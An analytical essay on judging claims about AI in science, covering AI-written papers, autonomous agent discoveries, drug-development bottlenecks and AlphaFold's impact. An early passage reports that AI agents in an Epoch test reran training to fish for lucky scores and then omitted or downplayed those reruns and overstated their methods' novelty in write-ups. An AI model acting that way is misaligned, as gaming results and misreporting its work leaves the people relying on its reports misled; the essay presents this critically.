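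How much a success shows depends on how many attempts were made. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that produced a manuscript that passed the first round of peer review at a machine-learning workshop. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions. As Salzberg points out, the team submitted three AI-written papers and the reviewers rejected two. At that rate, three papers of average quality would get at least one acceptance 97% of the time. One success in three tries is also compatible with a true acceptance rate for the system's papers anywhere from about 1% to 91%, so the experiment shows that the system can get a paper accepted but gives almost no information about how often it would.

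AI agents have started hiding failed attempts. In Epoch's test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted its reruns.

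In their write-ups, the agents also described the new techniques in detail without making clear that they did little or came from existing work. A laboratory that relied on these reports would have believed it had two new techniques. Owen and Bye also had to correct Sol's result for speed. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human gain, but its technique made training much slower, and at similar running times the part that followed the rules achieved only 15%.

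Full reporting doesn't protect readers if the data can't be trusted. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a graduate student at MIT, released a preprint reporting that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after receiving an AI tool for designing them, and that patents and new products also increased. The field had lacked such evidence of usefulness and impact from a working laboratory, and the media covered the preprint widely. In 2025 MIT announced that it was seeking the paper's retraction because of concerns about the integrity of the research. McGreivy, who was already a sceptic, had cited the paper in early drafts of his article as an example of real progress.

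Checking the baseline or looking for data leakage would not have helped, because those checks assume that the data are real. The assessor has to ask who else has seen the data and whether another group has found the same effect. Discarding the preprint returns the best estimate of AI's usefulness for finding materials to what it was before the preprint came out, but doesn't show that AI is useless for this.

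### What was new, and what the AI did itself

A result can be correct and fully reported but already known, or people may have done more of the work than the headline suggests. Researchers have disputed whether materials made by robots were new, and some announced AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were already in the literature.

Anthropic's first biological discovery raised both questions. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 23 September 2026) credits the find to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene is in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

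*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's team gave Claude a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and asked it to look for unknown systems built around reverse transcriptases. Its agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent made the find while inspecting the sequence next to an odd enzyme, where it noted repeats it could see "by eye". Before filing its report, the agent checked whether known systems or published papers already explained the repeats.

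Human scientists did the laboratory work. They found that the cell produces a set of distinct short RNAs from the repeats, but they haven't shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. The preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, concludes that language models can notice anomalies and begin biological discoveries by themselves.

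Many biologists thought "discovery" was too strong a word. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that the agents flagged a pattern around a known enzyme but did not find a new DNA sequence. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

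Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had made the discovery first. The team had not published the work but had shared it with Claude. The journalist Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding". He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a New York Times article that The Irish Times reprinted in 2026.

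If Anthropic is right, two groups noticed the pattern independently, which makes it more likely to be real. It also makes Claude's contribution smaller, because the Copenhagen team might well have published the pattern anyway. If the conversations did reach the model or the people directing it, the search involved a form of data leakage. The complete instructions and session transcripts would help outsiders judge how much people steered the agents, and dated records from Copenhagen could show who noticed the pattern first.

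Autonomy is easier to judge one step at a time. People chose the enzyme family and the database, built the software that ran the agents, reviewed the reports and did the experiments. The agents planned and carried out the search, and one of them found something it had not been told to look for. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses "agentic scientific system" for AI that plans and runs research on a computer, and "AI Scientist" for one that also tests its hypotheses and revises them based on the results. This search fits the first definition much better. It is good evidence that AI agents can find promising anomalies in a huge database, but estimating how often they do would require knowing what happened to the other 18 reports.

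### When the critic is wrong

The same checks apply to claims that a technology is overhyped. A critic can test a weak version of the AI, just as a developer can compare the AI with a weak baseline, and either error leads to a wrong estimate of the expectation gap.

The most common problem is that the test used an old model. McGreivy concluded in 2025 that AI would probably be a normal tool of incremental progress in science. His evidence came largely from specialised networks in papers published by early 2023, and he explicitly left out the use of language models for background research and writing. He may still be right about specialised networks for fluid equations, but his review can't be used to judge the research agents of late 2026. Epoch's result is also becoming outdated, since both companies had released newer models by the time it appeared. Owen and Bye note that recent models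 score far better than models would have a year earlier, and they plan to repeat the test.

AI can also fail at one task but succeed at a similar one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and tested them on public benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because it uses their best methods and limits the researchers' time. Still, someone who had read only Epoch's result would probably not have expected the agents to do so well.

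McGreivy and Hakim's review of weak baselines does not cover weather forecasting, although the atmosphere is a fluid. McGreivy lists AI weather forecasting among the real successes, with forecasts up to 20% more accurate than those of traditional physics-based models, though at a lower resolution.

Other critics hold a model to a standard it was never meant to meet. Salzberg argues that DNA alone cannot predict how genes behave, because heart and brain cells contain the same DNA but behave differently. That is a valid objection to a model that gives one answer for the whole body, but some of these models, including Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, make separate predictions for different cell types. His argument doesn't establish how accurate those predictions are.

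Demanding perfection is a simpler form of the same mistake. Suppose a laboratory can afford to test 200 compounds for a new drug. If it chooses them in its usual way, 1% work, so it finds two. If an AI model chooses them, 10% work, so the laboratory finds 20. The laboratory would then have ten times as many compounds to develop, even though a critic could truthfully report that the model was wrong 180 times.

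## Estimating the effect on science and medicine

Finding ten times as many working compounds will not give patients ten times as many drugs, because each compound still has to pass years of tests in animals and people. To estimate a tool's impact, an assessor can list the steps from the first idea to the outcome that matters, mark the steps the tool changes, and look for the bottleneck, the slowest step, which limits the gain from speeding up the others.

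A hypothetical drug programme lasts 12 years, at the short end of the 12-to-15-year average given in *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023), a report from the British health-research foundation Wellcome. An AI tool makes discovery ten times faster and changes nothing else.

| Step | Years without the tool | Years with it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery: choosing a target in the body and designing a molecule | 4 | 0.4 |
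| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 | 1 |
| Phase I: is the drug safe in a small group of people? | 1 | 1 |
| Phase II: does it seem to work in patients? | 2 | 2 |
| Phase III: does it work in a large trial? | 3 | 3 |
| Review by the regulator | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 8.4 |

The programme is 12 / 8.4 = 1.43 times as fast. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the general formula:

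overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the tool affects, and s is how many times faster the tool makes that share. The term 1 − p is the share the tool doesn't affect, and p/s is what the affected share shrinks to. With p = 4/12 and s = 10, the formula gives 1.43 again.

However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − p), which is 1.5 in this example. An AI that designed the molecule instantly would save only another five months. So news that a model now designs molecules 100 times faster, up from ten, should hardly change anyone's estimate of when patients will get the drug.

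The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the tool creates no new work. If checking the AI's molecules takes an extra six months, the speed-up falls to 1.35. The formula also describes how long one programme takes, not how many drugs a company produces. A company that can afford five trials a year will still run five even if AI gives it fifty molecules to choose from.

### Better choices can matter more than speed

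The company in that example would gain more from knowing which five molecules to test. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase II, 30% pass, and 60% of those pass Phase III and reach the market, for a total of 18 drugs. If AI helps the company pick better candidates and 45% pass Phase II, 27 reach the market, or 1.5 times as many.

The company has to pay for 45 Phase III trials instead of 30, but it runs 3.7 Phase II trials for each successful drug, down from 5.6. This gain requires better candidates. If the company instead raised the pass rate to 45% by relaxing the standard for passing Phase II, most of the extra drugs would fail in Phase III.

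Shaywitz, Andreas Bender and their co-authors tested this more systematically in a journal article that Shaywitz (2026) describes in *AI in Drug R&D*. They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at different stages of drug development. Raising the success rate in clinical trials, especially around Phase II, had the greatest effect. In an essay for the OECD, Szalay similarly argued that AI could make drugs fail less often in trials but would not remove the need for trials.

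Much of the work on AI focuses on an earlier stage, finding molecules that bind to a target. Data are plentiful, and a laboratory can quickly check whether a molecule binds. But databases already list more than a million molecules with known biological activity, while only thousands of drugs have reached the market. AlphaFold, which helps drug designers see where a molecule might bind, also contributes mainly at this stage.

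Daphne Koller, who founded the drug company insitro, divides drug development into three tasks: linking a disease to a mechanism, making a drug that acts on the mechanism, and matching the drug to patients. AI has made its most visible progress on the second task, but even a perfect molecule will fail if the mechanism doesn't cause the disease.

Companies tend to avoid this risk by choosing mechanisms they already trust. Shaywitz cites Koller's finding that about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved only 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Over the previous decade, the number of drugs in development nearly doubled, but the number of new targets entering each year fell sharply. An AI that only made molecules cheaper to design might add another drug for one of those 37 targets.

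A drug trial can fail even when the company chose the right mechanism. For instance, too little of the drug may have reached the right tissue, and a better molecule could fix that.

### The clinical record at the end of 2026

By mid-October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The agency's list, *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026*, contains 46 drugs up to 9 October, and neither of the two leading candidates, rentosertib and zasocitinib, is among them. The FDA does not record whether a company used AI to discover a drug, so any count depends on how one defines AI discovery.

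Finding a drug faster can achieve little by itself. DSP-1181, an early example, entered human trials in 2020, and the BBC called it a world first. Its developers found the molecule in less than a year, compared with an average of about 4.5 years, but dropped the drug in 2022 (IntuitionLabs, 2026). In 2024 another company, Recursion, reported on a mid-stage trial of its drug for a condition of the brain's blood vessels. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) says the drug was safe but showed little evidence of working.

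Rentosertib has done better. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. In a Phase II trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20.3. The trial lasted only 12 weeks and divided 71 patients among four groups, so fewer than 20 received that dose. The first patient in the Phase III trial received the drug on 9 September 2026. Success in that trial would be evidence that AI can help choose the mechanism, which is Koller's first task, but one drug isn't enough to estimate how often it can.

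Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is much closer to the market. In June, Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that it had beaten an approved pill, deucravacitinib (Sotyktu). After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold (2026), the trial's principal investigator, gives these figures in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*. The FDA should decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

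Approval would probably bring headlines about the first AI-discovered drug, but that label is disputable because, as IntuitionLabs points out, the designers relied on physics-based modelling. The trial is better evidence of how much a good molecule matters. Both pills block the same protein, TYK2, so the company behind the older pill had already found a mechanism that worked. The better molecule still more than doubled the share of patients with clear skin, a large benefit from molecule design, the stage of drug discovery that critics consider least important. How much patients gain also depends on their other options, and the FDA approved a different new psoriasis drug, Icotyde, in March 2026.

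Results for individual drugs are weak evidence of how AI-discovered drugs do on average. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) cites a count of 117 drugs developed with AI that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed Phase I. *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* (Dubach, 2026) describes a "Phase II wall", citing a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues. In that study, AI-discovered drugs passed Phase I 80% to 90% of the time, well above the usual rate, but Phase II about 40% of the time, which is roughly normal.

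The apparent wall at Phase II may not be real. Only ten drugs in that study had finished Phase II, and four had succeeded, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. It would take around 80 completed Phase II trials to have a good chance of telling a 45% success rate from a 30% one. Too few have finished to show whether AI has raised the Phase II success rate, which is the improvement that would matter most.

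The lack of approvals is also weak evidence against AI. In the hypothetical programme, a drug that enters Phase I in 2020 reaches the market in 2027 if everything goes well. But investors may have expected more by now. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. It also quotes the article by Bender, Shaywitz and colleagues, which calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and notes that many of AI's supporters promised much shorter timelines. Santoro (2026) argues that investors have not yet allowed for the difference between finding molecules, where AI has helped a great deal, and running the costly trials in which most drugs fail.

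### Curing most diseases within a decade

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects a far larger effect. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI could compress the progress human biologists would make in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. Those 5 to 10 years would start once AI is more capable than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, which he thought could happen as early as 2026.

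Rodriques objected on Hard Fork that trials would take years even without regulation. To learn whether a drug delays dementia, for example, researchers have to wait and see who develops dementia. A recent cancer drug supports his view that regulators are often not the main obstacle. *Revolution drug heralded as a pancreatic cancer breakthrough cleared by FDA* (Wu, 2026) reports that the FDA approved Rasonque, for metastatic pancreatic cancer, a month after the company completed its submission. If every review were that fast, the hypothetical programme would still take about seven and a half years, six of them in trials.

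Amdahl's law alone doesn't refute Amodei, because his forecast is about the total amount of progress. Companies could test hundreds of AI-designed drugs side by side, and ten times as many drugs might come out each year. But the first ones would take years to arrive. If discovery became ten times faster tomorrow and the other steps stayed the same, patients would get only drugs that were already in development, at the usual rate, for the next 8.4 years. To fit 50 years' worth of new drugs into ten, regulators would have to approve the remaining 41.6 years' worth in the last 1.6 years, which is 26 times the usual rate. Companies would also have to recruit enough patients for all those trials.

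The forecast is therefore more plausible for biology than for medicine. Researchers can use cells that divide every day to learn how a protein works, and they can start the next experiment the same week.

Amodei anticipated the objection about trials. He argued that they are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly or ambiguously, and pointed out that regulators cleared the first COVID-19 vaccines within months. The statistics partly support him. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well might need about 500 patients instead of 2,000, and recruiting them would be much quicker. But if the disease takes three years to get worse, the researchers still have to follow each patient for about three years.

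Biomarkers could shorten that wait. A biomarker is an early measurement, such as cholesterol in the blood, that predicts a later outcome, such as a heart attack. If biomarkers halved the time spent in Phases II and III, the hypothetical programme would take 5.9 years instead of 8.4, about half the original 12. Regulators already accept some biomarkers. In July 2026 the FDA approved Lipfendra to reduce LDL cholesterol, and Trutakna to reduce protein in the urine of people with a kidney disease.

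Shaywitz, who once worked on biomarkers at the drug company Merck, warns that it takes a long time to validate a new one. Researchers have to show that the early signal predicts the later outcome, so they usually need patients in whom they have observed both. AI might suggest a thousand candidates in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to wait years for the patients' outcomes. Blood samples stored from old trials could help, since the outcomes are already known, but only for diseases where such samples exist.

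Companies also have little commercial reason to validate biomarkers, because a proven biomarker helps their competitors too, unlike a molecule, which they can patent. Shaywitz suggests that disease foundations and public funders could pay for the work instead, which would be a good use of money for anyone who wants AI to shorten drug development.

As of December 2026, the expectation that AI will have cured most diseases by 2036 is very probably too optimistic. Rodriques's thirty years would leave time for three consecutive programmes of 8.4 years, with researchers using what they learned from the patients in each one to plan the next.

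### Where scientists' saved time goes

Most scientists don't develop drugs, so their work can speed up without waiting for clinical trials. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, records of 2,690 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the researchers used AI every day. On average, they reported saving almost 7 hours a week and spending most of that time on more research.

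For someone who works 45 hours a week, saving 7 hours means doing the same work in 38, a speed-up of 1.18. But *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that 88% of scientists spent more than a tenth of their saved time checking what the AI produced, and nearly half spent more than a quarter. If checking takes a quarter of the saved time, the net saving is 5.25 hours and the speed-up is 1.13. The 7 hours is also the scientists' own estimate, like the six months for Kosmos, and Google has an interest in a high figure because it sells AI.

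The survey suggests that the bottleneck is already moving. 44% of respondents said their main constraint had shifted to a later stage of research over the previous two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

A backlog can still be useful. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year, and AI increases the number of candidates from 40 to 400. If one in ten is true and the laboratory picks at random, it confirms two a year on average with either list. If it can rank the candidates well enough that three in ten of its picks are true, it confirms six without buying any equipment. The gain comes from better choices, as in Phase II.

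Codreanu thinks that AI could help rank hypotheses by scoring their feasibility, novelty and expected value. The study did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, but he suspects that many are worth considering. Robots could help reduce the backlog by running more experiments. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

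Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) gives much larger estimates. It analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled several scenarios for how far AI might accelerate research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, puts the speed-up in computational fields at about twofold with current technology and up to 16-fold in the most optimistic case. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

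In the optimistic case, AI makes research 16 times faster. By Amdahl's law, this would require AI to affect at least 94% of the work, even if it did that part instantly. In a biology laboratory that spends 40% of its time on experiments, AI that did everything else instantly would make the work only 2.5 times faster. A larger speedup would require faster experiments or fewer wasted ones.

People also may not use AI where it would help most. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the scientists in Anthropic's data used AI most for tasks it already does well, rather than for the problems they considered hardest. In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI's Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found a similar concentration in over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, with reading and writing accounting for more than half of the average scientist's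 use.

In a survey for the same study, 98% of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. This figure doesn't show how large an increase they expected, because someone who expects a 5% increase counts the same as someone who expects a tenfold one. The participants had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so the sample probably included few sceptics.

### Could AI slow science down?

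Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who catalogued data leakage, think even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they point out that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously over the past century, but progress has stayed flat or slowed by several measures. If writing papers isn't what limits progress, producing them faster may not help. They compare it to adding lanes to a road that leads to a toll booth, which makes the queue worse.

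Suppose a field publishes 2,000 papers a year, of which 100 are important, and its scientists have time to read 1,000 properly. If they pick at random, they find 50 of the important ones. AI then adds 4,000 papers, 50 of them important. The field now has 150 important papers among 6,000, and scientists who still read 1,000 at random find only 25. They build on half as much important work as before, even though the field produces more of it.

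Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI lets researchers predict things without understanding them. Astronomers who thought the Sun went around the Earth could make their predictions more accurate by adding circles to the planets' orbits. With better tools for adding circles, they might have kept the wrong theory longer.

The best data on how AI changes what scientists study come from James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues. As Physics World reports, they analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and used a language model to identify almost 310,000 that used AI. Scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers on average and received almost five times as many citations. But the AI-assisted papers covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other papers did, and scientists who built on them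 engaged with each other 22% less.

A likely reason is that AI needs data, so researchers who use it move to topics where data are plentiful. Shaywitz compares the same tendency in drug discovery to searching for keys under the streetlight. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about half the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

These findings are open to several objections. The productivity figures may mostly reflect who adopts AI, because ambitious scientists with large teams probably publish more anyway. A 5% narrowing is small, and it could even be efficient if scientists are concentrating on topics where progress has become possible. Most of the papers were also written before scientists had chatbots or research agents, which can work with far less specialised data. Most of the scientists Google surveyed said that AI gave them more access to ideas from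 other disciplines and that research agendas were becoming broader.

The slow growth in progress has other possible causes. Economists have found that new ideas become harder to discover as a field matures, so a century of extra papers may have kept progress from slowing further.

AI can also help scientists choose which papers to read. Suppose the field with 6,000 papers uses AI to select the 1,000 most promising, and the selection includes 120 of the 150 important ones. Scientists can read all 1,000 and find those 120, more than twice as many as before AI. But if the selection is biased towards fashionable topics, it may discard the papers that would have changed the field. A funder could test for this by having experts read a random sample of the discarded papers every year.

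## Protein structure prediction: AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

Biologists have been able to download AlphaFold 2 and its predictions since July 2021. That is long enough to test claims about what it can do and how useful it is, but a typical drug programme that began with one of its predictions would not have reached patients yet.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and biologists can read their order cheaply from DNA. Finding the folded shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). A computer can't try every shape, because even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Checking ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁶ years.

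### How AlphaFold 2 finds the shape

AlphaFold 2 narrows the search with evidence from evolution. Suppose positions 12 and 87 of a protein touch when it folds, and their amino acids have opposite electric charges, which attract. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 12 would push the two apart and might ruin the protein. A second mutation that reverses the charge at position 87 would repair it. Over millions of years, surviving species could end up like this:

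| Species | Position 12 | Position 87 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | Negative |
| B | Positive | Negative |
| C | Negative | Positive |
| D | Negative | Positive |

The two positions change together, which is weak evidence that they touch. C and D may have inherited both changes from one ancestor, or both positions may touch a third position rather than each other. The method therefore works best with many varied sequences.

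*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system turns such hints into a structure. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre.

1. The software searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position.
2. It sets up a second table, the pair map, with an entry for every pair of positions. A protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries.
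3. A neural network called the Evoformer refines both tables in 48 rounds. Positions that change together alter the pair map, and the pair map affects how the network weighs the sequences. The network also compares pairs in threes, because distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart.
4. A second network starts with all the amino acids at the same point, then moves and turns each one separately until a structure emerges.
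5. The software feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process several times.
6. Each position gets a confidence score from 0 to 100.

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment. They then used the trained network to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on these and the archive's structures. The confidence scores were informative but fallible, as their correlation with actual accuracy was 0.76 across 10,795 protein chains.

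### What AlphaFold 3 changes

AlphaFold 3 keeps the pair map but relies much less on the table of related sequences. It produces the final structure with a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use. Abramson, Adler and colleagues trained it by adding random noise to atom positions in known structures and having it recover the true positions (*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, 2024). To predict a new structure, the model starts with random positions and removes the noise step by step.

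AlphaFold 2 positioned whole amino acids, so it could predict only protein structures. AlphaFold 3 positions individual atoms, so it can also predict how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA, metal ions or a small molecule such as a drug.

The diffusion model also introduced a new kind of error. Many proteins have disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually drew these as loose ribbons, but a diffusion model tends to produce sharply defined structures even where its predictions are uncertain, so it can show a compact structure that doesn't exist. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model to the training data, which trained the new model to produce ribbons too. The false structures that remain usually have very low confidence scores, so users who check the scores can catch most of them.

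### CASP, the blind contest

The evidence for AlphaFold's capability comes largely from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories are about to solve or have not yet made public, and release only the sequences. Entrants predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. Assessors may not enter the part of the contest they judge (CASP, 2026).

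The best-known score lays the prediction over the experimental structure and counts how many amino acids are close to their true positions:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 70%, 88%, 95% and 99% scores 88. CASP's assessors had long treated 90 as equal to experimental accuracy, because two experiments on the same protein also produce slightly different structures.

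According to Hill and Stein, the winning team's average score rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone in 2020 was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. The baseline was strong because AlphaFold 2 was competing with the best methods from laboratories around the world. Data leakage was also very unlikely.

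Later CASP rounds made the remaining problems clearer. In 2022, the largest gains were for complexes of several proteins. For the 2024 round, *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports no incorrect folds for single domains, the parts of a protein that fold on their own. But *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. CASP describes the 2024 results as a possible plateau.

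AlphaFold 3's main advance over AlphaFold 2 is that it can handle molecules other than proteins. For proteins, its gains were small. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found it slightly better than AlphaFold 2 for complexes, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of predictions for each target. AlphaFold 3 also did better on the easier targets but not on the harder ones.

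The 2026 round concentrated on areas where AI has yet to succeed, including antibodies bound to their targets, drug-like molecules, RNA and proteins that change shape. The assessors' results were due just before a conference in Rome at the end of November. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes, according to a Xinhua report, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026). Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best structure. The report relies on the Tianjin center and gives rankings without accuracy scores. All the teams, including the winner, may still have got most antibodies wrong, so the rankings are not evidence that the plateau is over.

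### What biologists did with the predictions

Google DeepMind published its first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021. The economists Hill and Stein noticed that these gave biologists new information about only some proteins. About 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a database of especially important ones already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little to what biologists knew about them. The other proteins now had a structure for the first time.

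Hill and Stein found that research on the unsolved proteins grew by 16% to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, depending on how they counted papers about several proteins. By 2024, the relative increase had reached 35% to 40%. For example, if papers on the solved proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,100 a year (a factor of 1.10) and papers on the unsolved ones rose from 100 to 134 (a factor of 1.34), the relative increase would be 22%, because 1.34 / 1.10 is about 1.22. Hill and Stein left out papers that report structures, so these figures cover other research, such as work on what a protein does or how it contributes to disease.

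The two groups grew at similar rates before 2021, and by 2024 papers about the unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. Both facts suggest that AlphaFold caused much of the change. However, the increase is relative, so biologists may have moved from familiar proteins to unfamiliar ones without doing more research overall.

Hill and Stein give an example from research on how sperm and egg cells fuse. The biochemist Andrea Pauli and her team knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer, but not how it recognises sperm. With AlphaFold's help, they hypothesised that three sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer. One of the three, Tmem81, had no known structure and no known role in reproduction. The team then confirmed this in the laboratory.

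AlphaFold changed how scientists solve protein structures, but it did not replace those scientists. They deposited about as many structures in the Protein Data Bank after AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021 as before, and leading journals kept publishing them. In X-ray crystallography, a scientist fires X-rays at a protein crystal and works out the structure from the pattern they make. This is much easier with a similar structure as a starting point. Among proteins with no known relative, just under half of the structures were solved this way before AlphaFold and about 70% afterwards, often starting from an AlphaFold prediction.

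A study by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, compared scientists whose work built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists and with those who had adopted other leading methods of the same period (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025, *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*).

| Outcome | AlphaFold 2 users compared with other structural biologists | Users of other leading methods |
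|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | 45% to 49% more | Smaller increase |
| Papers published per researcher | 2.5% more | Mostly similar |
| Citations per researcher | 8% more | Mostly smaller increase |
| Citations in clinical articles | No clear difference | Mostly no clear difference |

The first row seems to contradict Hill and Stein, but both could be right if AlphaFold users had produced only a small share of all structures. If they had produced half, a 47% increase in their output would have raised the total by more than 23%. If they had produced a tenth, the total would have risen by less than 5%, which could pass unnoticed. Part of the difference may also come from who adopts AlphaFold, since Hill and Stein cite research showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to use it.

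Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers, but they acknowledge that they can't establish cause. They also counted anyone who cited AlphaFold 2 or work based on it as a user, which overstates how many people use it regularly. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the method and the report. Google DeepMind (2025) summarises the result by saying that researchers using AlphaFold 2 "see" an increase of over 40% in their submissions, which many readers would take to mean that AlphaFold caused the increase.

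Hill and Stein's comparison is better evidence of usefulness because the proteins that already had a structure in 2021 were not chosen with AlphaFold in mind. The two studies agree on direction. AlphaFold users worked on more unusual proteins, and *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that a long decline in the study of novel proteins has halted. This is the opposite of the narrowing that Evans and his colleagues found across AI-assisted papers in general. AlphaFold may be an exception because it supplied information about proteins that had none, so biologists no longer had to stay with those that already had data.

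### What 200 million predictions replace

By July 2022 the AlphaFold database contained predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly every one whose sequence was known. Researchers have solved the structures of about 130,000 by experiment. The database isn't worth the $20 trillion it would cost to solve 200 million structures at $100,000 each, because nobody would have paid to solve most of them and nobody has looked at most of the predictions.

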